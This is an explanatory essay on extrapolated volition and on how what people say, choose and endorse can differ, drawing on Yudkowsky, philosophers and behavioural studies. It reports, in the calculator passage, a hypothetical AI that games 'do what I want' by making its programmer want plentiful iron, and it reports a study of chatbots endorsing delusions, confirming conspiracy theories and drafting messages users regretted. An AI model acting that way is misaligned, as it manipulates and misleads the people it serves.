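# How far a person's extrapolated volition could differ from what they want now

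## What extrapolated volition means and how its distance from present wants is described

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want after some specified improvement in their knowledge, thinking or character. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who wanted to describe what a very powerful AI should do for people whose requests may rest on mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A anyway has not helped him.

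Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what went wrong with Fred's choice. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, and he will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have picked box B had he known the diamond was in it. These accounts agree in Fred's case but may not agree in other cases. Disappointment and regret are facts about how Fred will feel later, while what he would have chosen with better information is a fact about him now. A person can end up content with something he would have refused had he understood it.

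The better-informed Fred is so close to the real one that people skip the extrapolation and say "Fred wants box B". In a harder case, Yudkowsky asks a hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of computers, what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of schooling, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. The different Freds who might result would probably write different programs. Even so, some of his present wishes are already relevant. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine that filled the solar system with them.

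### The parts of the formula

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), concerns humanity rather than one person like Fred, and he says explicitly that its target is the volition of a population. An AI would extrapolate people's wishes and act on the ones they turned out to share. "Coherent" means that the AI should act only on the consistent parts of people's extrapolated wants, not that anyone's wants will be consistent overall. According to the entry on CEV at LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, people now often use the term for what an idealised version of a single person would want.

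Four parts of the formula apply to a single person. Knowing more corrects factual beliefs, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. Thinking faster lets the person reason further from the same beliefs. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks would see and prefer a simpler scheme after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well. Being more the person one wishes to be changes the wants themselves, by weakening or strengthening the parts of their character that the person would change if given the choice. Growing up further adds years of development with other people. The full phrase is "had grown up farther together", and Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate anyone as though they had made every decision "alone in a padded cell".

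A further clause requires the AI to check whether Fred wants a given desire to count at all before working out what an improved Fred would want. In the ideal version of the improvement that Yudkowsky describes, someone inserts new knowledge into a person's mind, has the person sit and think for a year, or watches what they believe after another fifty years of growing up. The AI would only approximate this by estimating the result from a detailed model of that mind.

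His later restatement for individuals has a shorter list. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website of explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more "reflectivity", which means knowing oneself better and having somewhat more self-control. It no longer lists growing up separately, and it covers the wish to be a better person mainly through self-knowledge and self-control. The entry notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control the others.

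Philosophers had worked on similar ideas for a century. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good might be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed similar full-information views, which Rosati (1995) named "Ideal Advisor" theories. Another forerunner is the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Nelson Goodman, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit. But crazy88 and a co-author point out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) that the philosophers were mostly trying to define what is good for a person, whereas an AI that extrapolates volitions only has to find out with reasonable accuracy what a person values.

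### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe the gap between a present want and an extrapolated one. One of them, distance, combines how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present self with how firm the steps leading to it were.

| Grade | Yudkowsky's test | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | The person's actual decision | A guest asks for orange juice. |
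| Short distance | The person would readily agree on hearing the explanation | The refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the guest, on hearing this, is happy with lemonade. |
| Medium distance | The person would need long education and argument, after which the volition would look obvious | A man wants to sue his sister over their mother's house. After a year of talk about what the feud would do to the family, he cannot think why he wanted to. |
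| Long distance | The present self finds the volition blankly incomprehensible | A four-year-old hears why an adult would want a fixed-rate mortgage. |

The juice example comes from LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition as a moral theory. The lawsuit example is a domestic version of another case in that entry, in which a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations dissuades someone from taking revenge on the Capulets. Yudkowsky reserves the term "long distance" for results that mean nothing to the present self. An adult can hardly give an example from his own future, because he already partly understands any want he could describe. Outrage at a result is not a sign of long distance either, because a person who is furious at a result has at least grasped what it is.

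Distance also does not measure how much a want has changed. Fred's switch from box A to box B is a complete reversal, yet the distance is short. Yudkowsky's medium-distance example is also a reversal. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified that he ever held it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

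Anyone can understand that conclusion, but it is distant because Fred could reach it only by accepting an account of his motives that he now denies, and then caring about the opinion of a calmer self he has never been. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely edited their own minds, the same conclusion would probably count as short-distance, because regretting an edit would seem as ordinary as regretting opening the wrong box. The distance assigned to a conclusion therefore depends partly on which kinds of change a person is used to.

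Spread is unpredictability in the result. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one, and only the last case is spread. It can come from quantum randomness, facts nobody knows, or calculations too large to carry out. The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. Someone who has not settled what kind of person to be will carry that uncertainty into many later decisions. But in Yudkowsky's example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

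Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's wants, though someone who is muddled on one point still has many firm wants. If a person would not want a banana on getting it, but would complain indignantly on not getting it, neither giving nor withholding the banana would satisfy them. Arbital gives a more realistic example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics produce circular preferences like these, for instance by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. No consistent ranking fits the diner's choices, but a helper could still offer all three toppings at once and see which one the diner takes, work out which the diner would enjoy most, or leave the choice alone and make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. The helper could also estimate what the diner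 would ask for after learning about circular preferences, and fall back on one of the simpler options if that request depended heavily on how someone explained the concept.

In the 2004 paper, all three quantities weaken the case for acting on a volition, and they weaken it faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Suppose that a person's unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow. In that case, Yudkowsky saw little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He called the three quantities ad hoc, expected to replace them with something more principled, and gave no units for them. "Medium distance" is therefore a rough label that two careful people could apply differently.

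### Four kinds of want

What a person wants now is the starting point for measuring how far their extrapolated volition differs, and it is less obvious than it sounds. The following example adds some details to one about a chocolate chip cookie in Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*. A woman stands at a café counter with a colleague, choosing between a cookie and an apple.

She says that she wants the apple, which is her stated want. Then she takes the cookie, which suggests that she wanted it more. This is her revealed preference. While eating it she wishes that cookies did not tempt her. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) calls this kind of wish a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her own desires. That evening she thinks it over. Her doctor has no worries about her diet, she enjoyed the cookie a lot, and she notices that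 she named the apple mainly to look disciplined in front of her colleague. She decides that wanting a cookie now and then is fine. Her approval, given with the relevant facts and arguments in view, is reflective endorsement.

In this small choice, her words and second-order desire favour the apple, while her behaviour and considered approval favour the cookie. The result could easily have been different if the doctor had been worried. Economists face a version of the same problem. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes a deadlock in welfare economics between approaches based on revealed preferences and those based on latent preferences, and argues that it persists because economists have failed to separate two senses of "preference".

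Reflective endorsement comes closest to extrapolated volition, but the woman does her own reflecting, in one evening, with the facts she has, while her extrapolated volition depends on improvements she may never make. Yudkowsky's "volition" can also be confused with Frankfurt's "second-order volitions". Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt means wanting a particular desire to be one's will, the desire that actually produces action. A person has second-order volitions today, whereas an AI or a friend would have to work out the volition Yudkowsky describes.

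### Why an extrapolation is not a forecast

Working out a person's extrapolated volition involves prediction, but it is different from forecasting what they will come to want. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky considers someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. He observes that an accurate model of this person will predict that they drink the bleach. The helpful act is to bring water. To find that answer, the AI has to keep the person's aims, replace the false belief with a true one, and run the decision again. In another comment in the same discussion, he grants that a future version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want anyone to treat that correct forecast as a reason to give him heroin.

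A longer forecast is no safer. According to Arbital, an AI that asked what civilisations will think in a thousand years would itself influence the answer, and if it stood aside, people might by then have tampered with their own brains and accidentally blissed themselves out. An extrapolation therefore needs a rule for telling changes of mind that are improvements from those that are damage. The proposed rule admits changes that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments, or understanding oneself better. LessWrong rules out influences that alter a mind without giving it a reason, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. An argument counts as valid if it meets the conditions that the person would themselves endorse for separating good arguments from things that merely change minds.

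The clearest example is a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill people. A forecast that they would want to kill after taking it would be correct. According to LessWrong's entry, killing would still not be right for them, and the altered self would want to do something other than what is right. This is because when a person uses the word "right" at a given moment, it refers to the result of extrapolating the mind they actually have at that moment, and imagining a different mind does not change that result.

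Yudkowsky had argued for this in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, an essay of August 2008, by comparing two calculators. Given 2 + 3, one calculator works out the sum. The other works out what it will display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks people who ask what they should do resemble the first calculator, while an AI told to "do what I want" resembles the second. If its programmer weakly wants something scarce, the AI can do better by making him strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying many of them. Its prediction that he will want iron comes true, but this doesn't help him. In the essay's simplified scoring, twenty units of something the programmer weakly desires score 20 points, and thirty units of something he strongly desires score 60.

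Someone can reject LessWrong's claim that "right" means the output of one's own extrapolation and still agree that the pill doesn't change the present person's extrapolated volition. The pill gives them no new knowledge or arguments, and it makes no change that they wish for.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under the same essay, asked whether a judgement about what one should do needs a date on it. He asked whether someone whose preferences change meant something different before the change or was mistaken at one of the two times, and what follows if the change came only from better information. LessWrong's answer is that the standard is fixed for one person at one moment, so a woman at thirty and the same woman at sixty can have different extrapolated volitions without either being in error. The pill and the diamond are easy cases because the first involves only rewiring and the second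 only new information. Ordinary experiences such as having a child, losing a faith or spending twenty years in a trade are harder to classify because they involve some of each, and anyone who wants to count the learning but not the rewiring has to separate the two.

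## The starting point: what people say, choose and endorse already differ

Saying how far a person's extrapolated volition differs from what they want now requires knowing what they want now. The simplest way to find out is to ask, but people do not always give the same answer twice.

### How steady a stated want is

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people answer the same questions, as part of testing how well AI models can imitate particular people. They asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would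 have matched 59.3% of individual answers.

So about one answer in five changed within two weeks. Many of the changes may have been small, because even a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a mismatch. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.76 on questions with ordered answers and 0.88 on yes-or-no questions. People's descriptions of their own personalities were steadier, with a correlation of 0.95. Park and colleagues mention measurement error, uncertainty and real changes of mind as possible causes, but two rounds of answers cannot show how much each contributed.

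The 85% figure that people often quote from an earlier version of this study describes the AI simulations, though it is easy to mistake for people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual personalities, explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves were. In the current version of the study, a simulation that drew on a two-hour interview and other survey answers matched 72.8% of a person's answers, about seven percentage points less than the person did when answering again.

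Because of this noise, an extrapolated self could differ from today's answers on a tenth of the questions even if the person's wants had not changed. As a rough model, suppose that a person has a settled answer to every question and gives it 89% of the time, with slips that are independent and rarely coincide. Two rounds of answers would then agree about 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89), close to what Park and colleagues found. Someone who knew all the settled answers would still disagree with about one in nine of the answers that the person gave on any one day. The model assumes that a settled answer exists, which may be false for questions the person had never thought about.

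Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one got, shows that people can lose track of an answer within minutes. By contrast, a person who changes an answer after two weeks may remember the old one and have a reason for the change. In the first choice blindness experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

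A preference between two strangers' faces matters little, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same test on moral opinions. They had 160 people in a park rate twelve statements on a paper questionnaire, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

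When a participant turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the board and came off the page, revealing the same statements with some of them reversed. A person who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The experimenter then asked the participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

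Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where someone claimed only afterwards to have sensed that something was wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters then judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

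Weak opinions explain only some of the missed reversals. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. An undetected reversal moved the rating by 4.4 points on average. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Among politically active participants, those who rated current issues noticed reversals more often than those who rated abstract principles.

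Hall and colleagues do not want to conclude that an opinion is unreal if its owner fails to notice its reversal, because that would mean half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest instead that people may be more flexible than their ratings imply. Another possible explanation is that people trust a form they have just filled in and reason honestly from what it appears to show. In either case, a fluent defence of a want is poor evidence that the person held it before being asked to defend it. The effect may even persist after the question, since Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes show an increased preference for the swapped item seconds after the choice.

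This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure what a person wants by what they endorse on reflection. If a friend or an AI tells someone that they want something and asks them to think it over, the person may give good reasons for wanting it and sincerely approve. The friend or AI can't learn anything from that approval without also finding out whether the person would have approved of the opposite.

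### When people do more of something than they want to

People know that they mostly err by using their phones too much, whereas random slips should push them in no particular direction. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports that social media and smartphones are among the top five activities that a sample of Americans think they do too much or too little. The paper defines a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, and describes an experiment designed to measure how much phone use fits that definition.

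About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people who reached a limit usually couldn't switch it off that day.

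Although nobody paid the participants to use the limits, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. Someone with full self-control would have no reason to pay for this, because they could put the phone down without it.

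The researchers also offered a separately randomised group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still down by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. Counting both the immediate effect of self-control problems and their later effect through habit, they estimate that people without such problems would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues still attributed about one-third of use to self-control problems.

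The participants in this experiment volunteered through social media advertisements and took part at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched their stated ideal, which probably made the limits more effective. The 31% figure depends on further assumptions about how habits fade. Even if it is right, people would still choose to spend roughly two-thirds of the time they now spend on these apps, so their considered want is for less of the same thing. People in both groups said their screen time had moved closer to their ideal, but the researchers found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression among those who received the bonus.

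People who set a time limit have told someone what they want, but social media companies mostly infer it from behaviour, by predicting which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this kind of inference with what users said. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all of them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

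Milli and colleagues found that users valued the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. But they valued its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18, and those tweets were much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm switched on. Judging by the time they spend, users prefer the algorithm's feed, but when asked, they barely prefer it overall and like its political choices less. These gaps are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

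A feed that follows what people say they want may not be one they would endorse on reflection. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets per user by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. The researchers did not ask whether users, on reflection, would want a feed that spared only their own side. Some probably would, and others would be embarrassed by it.

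Revealed preferences can also conflict with one another. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds, using a standard list of 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow broadly reflected their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values that users ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15.

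Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain the difference. The posts that people liked or reposted agreed fairly well with their stated values. The posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they detest may therefore receive more of them. This explanation is still a guess, because the engagement data came from only 149 people and nobody has tested the mechanism directly. In a replication, the algorithm's choices also agreed slightly with Republicans' values but still conflicted with Democrats'. Anyone who infers what a person wants from their behaviour has to decide whether to count following, liking or arguing.

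### Satisfaction now and regret later

An explicit rating such as a thumbs-up is hard to mistake for an objection, but it records what a person thinks at one moment, and they may think differently once they see what follows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes of mind in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They focused on disempowerment, their term for when a user ends up with false beliefs, makes judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured a conversation's potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation scored highly if a user asked Claude to decide whether their partner was a bad person and accepted its verdict without question.

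An AI model classified 1.5 million chatbot conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot endorsed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Milder cases were more common in conversations about personal matters, and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

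To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But some transcripts showed that harm had actually happened, as when users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, then came back to say that the messages did not sound like them and that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations showing that kind of harm were rated much lower than average.

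That contrast is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it appears. The researchers often recognised this harm by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings are almost to be expected. They did not follow the same person from a high rating to a later complaint, and they would have missed anyone who regretted a message but never told the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may give high ratings because they really want to hand certain decisions to somebody else. These people may still want this after thinking about it.

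Regret is also an unreliable sign that something has gone wrong, because it depends on the person finding out. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed, and ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of them continued to express belief in the theories, and conversations of this kind had higher ratings than average. A user who wrongly believes that his sister is spying on him may be grateful for the chatbot's help in cutting her off. He has stated that want, acted on it and approved of it afterwards, but his approval depends on the false belief. If he learned that she wasn't spying on him, he would probably want her back.

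### How more use can mean less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan formally model how people can keep using something that does them little good. They imagine a company that wants to make its users happy but can see only how much they use its platform. Each user has an impulsive side, System 1, which goes on to the next item if it is tempting, and a reflective side, System 2, which considers whether the item is worth the time. The user's happiness depends on what System 2 values, but the length of a visit depends on both systems.

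A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a person's use of an app can rise while its value to him falls. A man opens an app to see ten posts from his friends. Each post takes a minute to read and is worth 3 points to him, and he could get 1 point from spending that minute on something else. He therefore gains 2 points per post, or 20 in all. The filler after those posts is worth nothing to him, so he loses a point for every minute he spends on it.

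If he acted only on System 2, he would stop after ten minutes. Suppose instead that after the tenth post, and after each piece of filler, there is a 90% chance that he reads another piece on impulse. On average, he will then read 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 pieces of filler, which lengthens his visit to 19 minutes and reduces his gain to 11 points.

| What the app offers | Chance of being carried on to more filler | Average visit | Gain to the user |
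|---|---|---|---|
| 10 friends' posts, then filler | 0% | 10 minutes | 20 points |
| 10 friends' posts, then filler | 90% | 19 minutes | 11 points |
| 10 friends' posts, then filler | 98% | 59 minutes | −29 points |
| 19 friends' posts, then filler | 0% | 19 minutes | 38 points |

Average use is 19 minutes in two of these cases, but the man gains more than three times as much from 19 friends' posts as from ten followed by filler that keeps him scrolling. If the chance of his continuing to the next post is 98%, he would be better off never opening the app. If he foresaw this, he might, on reflection, delete it, and the use recorded by the platform would suddenly drop to zero after rising from 10 minutes to 59.

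Longer visits can also be good for him, as the 19 friends' posts show, so a platform cannot treat them all as a bad sign. It could offer to close the app automatically after ten minutes, a choice much like the one the phone limits gave people. He would want this if filler were keeping him there, but he would refuse it if he had nine more friends' posts to read. Milli and colleagues cite the model as one way for platforms to check whether they are serving System 1 without providing reflective value.

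### Whether a consistent set of wants lies underneath

The model assigns the man's real interests to System 2, and Allcott and colleagues similarly treat the amount people would choose in advance as the right amount. Many economists who study human error likewise treat a person's mistakes as an outer layer and try to recover the preferences beneath it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the errors went away. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

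Suppose a woman in a cafeteria chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Economists looking for her underlying preference will treat the effect of position as an error and ask what she would choose with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. But she already knows what cake and fruit are, and she has made no mistake in logic. Whichever item is in front looks more appealing to her. Perfect reasoning would help her act on a preference between the two, but it would not give her one, so even if she were ideally rational, she might still have the same feelings and take whatever was in front.

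If this is right, removing every error from a person's thinking could leave some of their wants as inconsistent as before. Their extrapolated volition would then contain no answer about cake or fruit, or different answers depending on how someone posed the question. The objection is strongest when a person understands both options and cares about them almost equally. It is weak for the person who reaches for bleach believing it is water, because he has a clear aim and one fact would show him that he is about to defeat it.

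The phone users fall somewhere in between. Most of them set limits without being paid to and kept to them for weeks, which suggests a more durable want than a passing response to the layout of a counter. Yet later, in bed with the phone, they also wanted something and knew perfectly well what it was. Calling the bedtime choice a mistake requires judging that the earlier choice has more authority, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that more data would settle that question.

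### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explain the reason in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things. One is a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse of self-control. Together they produce the person's policy, π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation:

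π = p(R)

An observer can see only π, and for any R, however strange, some p would produce exactly the same behaviour. Consider the woman from the earlier café example, who said she wanted an apple and took a cookie. Perhaps she wanted the cookie and was entirely rational. Perhaps she wanted above all to avoid the cookie, and her planner reliably picks the worst available action. Or perhaps she wanted nothing, and her hand moved by reflex. The last two explanations are absurd, but they fit her action as well as the ordinary explanation that she wanted the apple and gave in to temptation. Watching her in many other cafés would not rule them out, because each could be adjusted to fit whatever she did there.

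Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants to do whatever she does" requires little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account has to add a particular set of wants and a particular set of human weaknesses, so it will probably be more complicated. An observer who relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that people never make mistakes.

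What a person says is also behaviour, so asking people what they want does not avoid the problem of inferring wants from behaviour. When the woman says that she wants the apple, she may be reporting a want or trying to impress her colleague. People can usually tell which, but they rely on assumptions they already hold about human beings. They assume, for instance, that a stranger who trips on the stairs did not want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

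One reply is to take the assumptions from the person's own meta-preferences, which include second-order desires and views on how to settle conflicts between wants. Someone who sets a phone limit has in effect said that the evening's plan should outrank the impulse at bedtime. Armstrong has since proposed using meta-preferences to combine a person's conflicting wants. This allows one person to endorse their late-night scrolling and another to reject it, even when both face the same conflict.

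But an observer learns about meta-preferences from the same speech and behaviour as everything else. The woman's wish not to be tempted by cookies was partly for show, and a brief talk with herself changed it. Meta-preferences can also contradict each other, and they may not deserve more authority than the desires they are about. They can narrow down the possible answers, but someone still has to assume that a person's sincere statement about what they want counts for more than the behaviour that contradicts it.

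The other reply is to accept that assumptions are unavoidable and state them openly, so that people can see how much depends on them. One could assume that any action a person regrets was a mistake. That would correctly classify the messages that Claude's users wished they had not sent, but it would approve of everything done by the contented believers in conspiracies. One could instead assume that choices made in advance outrank choices made in the moment, which would imply that people want to spend about a third less time on certain apps. But advance plans can also be wrong. Someone who plans a joyless diet in January may understand their own needs better by the time they abandon it.

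Yudkowsky's formula also rests on normative assumptions, since it favours what a better-informed self would want, but it allows for muddle and so doesn't require the extrapolated person to be perfectly consistent. A careful extrapolator could repeat the extrapolation under several reasonable assumptions. Giving the man water instead of bleach would be right under nearly all of them, while the right amount of time on Instagram would vary.

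## Knowing more: how far information changes what people want

Replacing a false belief with a true one is the simplest of Yudkowsky's improvements, and the only one the man reaching for the bleach needs. Some philosophers use the same kind of correction in their theories of what is good for a person. They start from the idea that something is good for a person if the person desires it, then ask what the person would desire if they knew the facts. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows why the correction is needed, using the example of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.

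### What the informed self knows

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a demanding version of this repair in 1979. In his view, a desire is rational if it would survive exposure to logic and all the available relevant facts. The person has to bring these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. He wanted it to be free of value judgements, so that nobody tells the person what to care about.

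What a person's informed self would want can be a poor guide to what the person should get, because the two are in different situations. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, while a fully informed version of them would already know and have no wish to look. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self might want to spend the evening on a difficult proof, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's evening go well.

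The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by turning the informed self into an adviser. A person's good, he suggested, is what he "would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and reasoned without mistakes. An adviser who knows when the film starts would still want the actual person to look up the time.

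Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist choosing between milk and water. Water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that this is true whatever Lonnie believes or wants. The informed self who advises Lonnie is imaginary. But Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, stresses that facts about how the actual person is disposed to react determine what that self would want for him.

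Philosophers disagree about how much the informed self should know. Bernard Williams required only that it have no false beliefs, and David Lewis that it imagine its options accurately. Sidgwick required a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the desired thing would be like. Yudkowsky's proposal requires more than any of these, since in Arbital's wording people would know "everything the AI knew".

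*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) argues that Sidgwick's forecast is the reason for adding information. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which nobody can give her. If this is the reason for informing people, most facts don't matter. The woman has to know what living with this man would be like, and learning every fact of chemistry would not bring her closer to her extrapolated volition.

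David Enoch, whom Sobel is answering, doubts that people who base a person's good on that person's desires have any reason to improve those desires. He compares improving them to changing the battery in a watch. People change the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, there is no independent truth that better-informed desires could match more closely.

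Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They do this to give the person an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes, without any view about which one the person ought to prefer. This is a good answer for ice cream, because tasting a flavour properly barely changes the taster, but it is less helpful when information changes what the person cares about.

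### Correcting a means or changing an end

When Fred learns where the diamond is, he corrects his choice of means, but his end, what he wants for its own sake, does not change.

Sobel's example of a man who has never tasted pineapple is harder to classify. He does not want pineapple now but would love it if he tried it. One could say that he wanted pleasant food all along and has just discovered another source of it. The philosopher Donald Hubin favours this kind of account, which gives authority only to the things a person already wants for their own sake. One could equally say that tasting pineapple gave him a new desire. He would probably be happy either way, so the choice of description matters little.

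Experience can also turn a means into an end. In a later stage of Railton's example, Lonnie travels more, repeatedly feels ill, and finds that clear drinks help while milk makes things worse. He first wants clear drinks because they make him feel better, but eventually he wants them for their own sake and dislikes milk on his travels, even when he isn't dehydrated. No single fact he learned accounts for the change.

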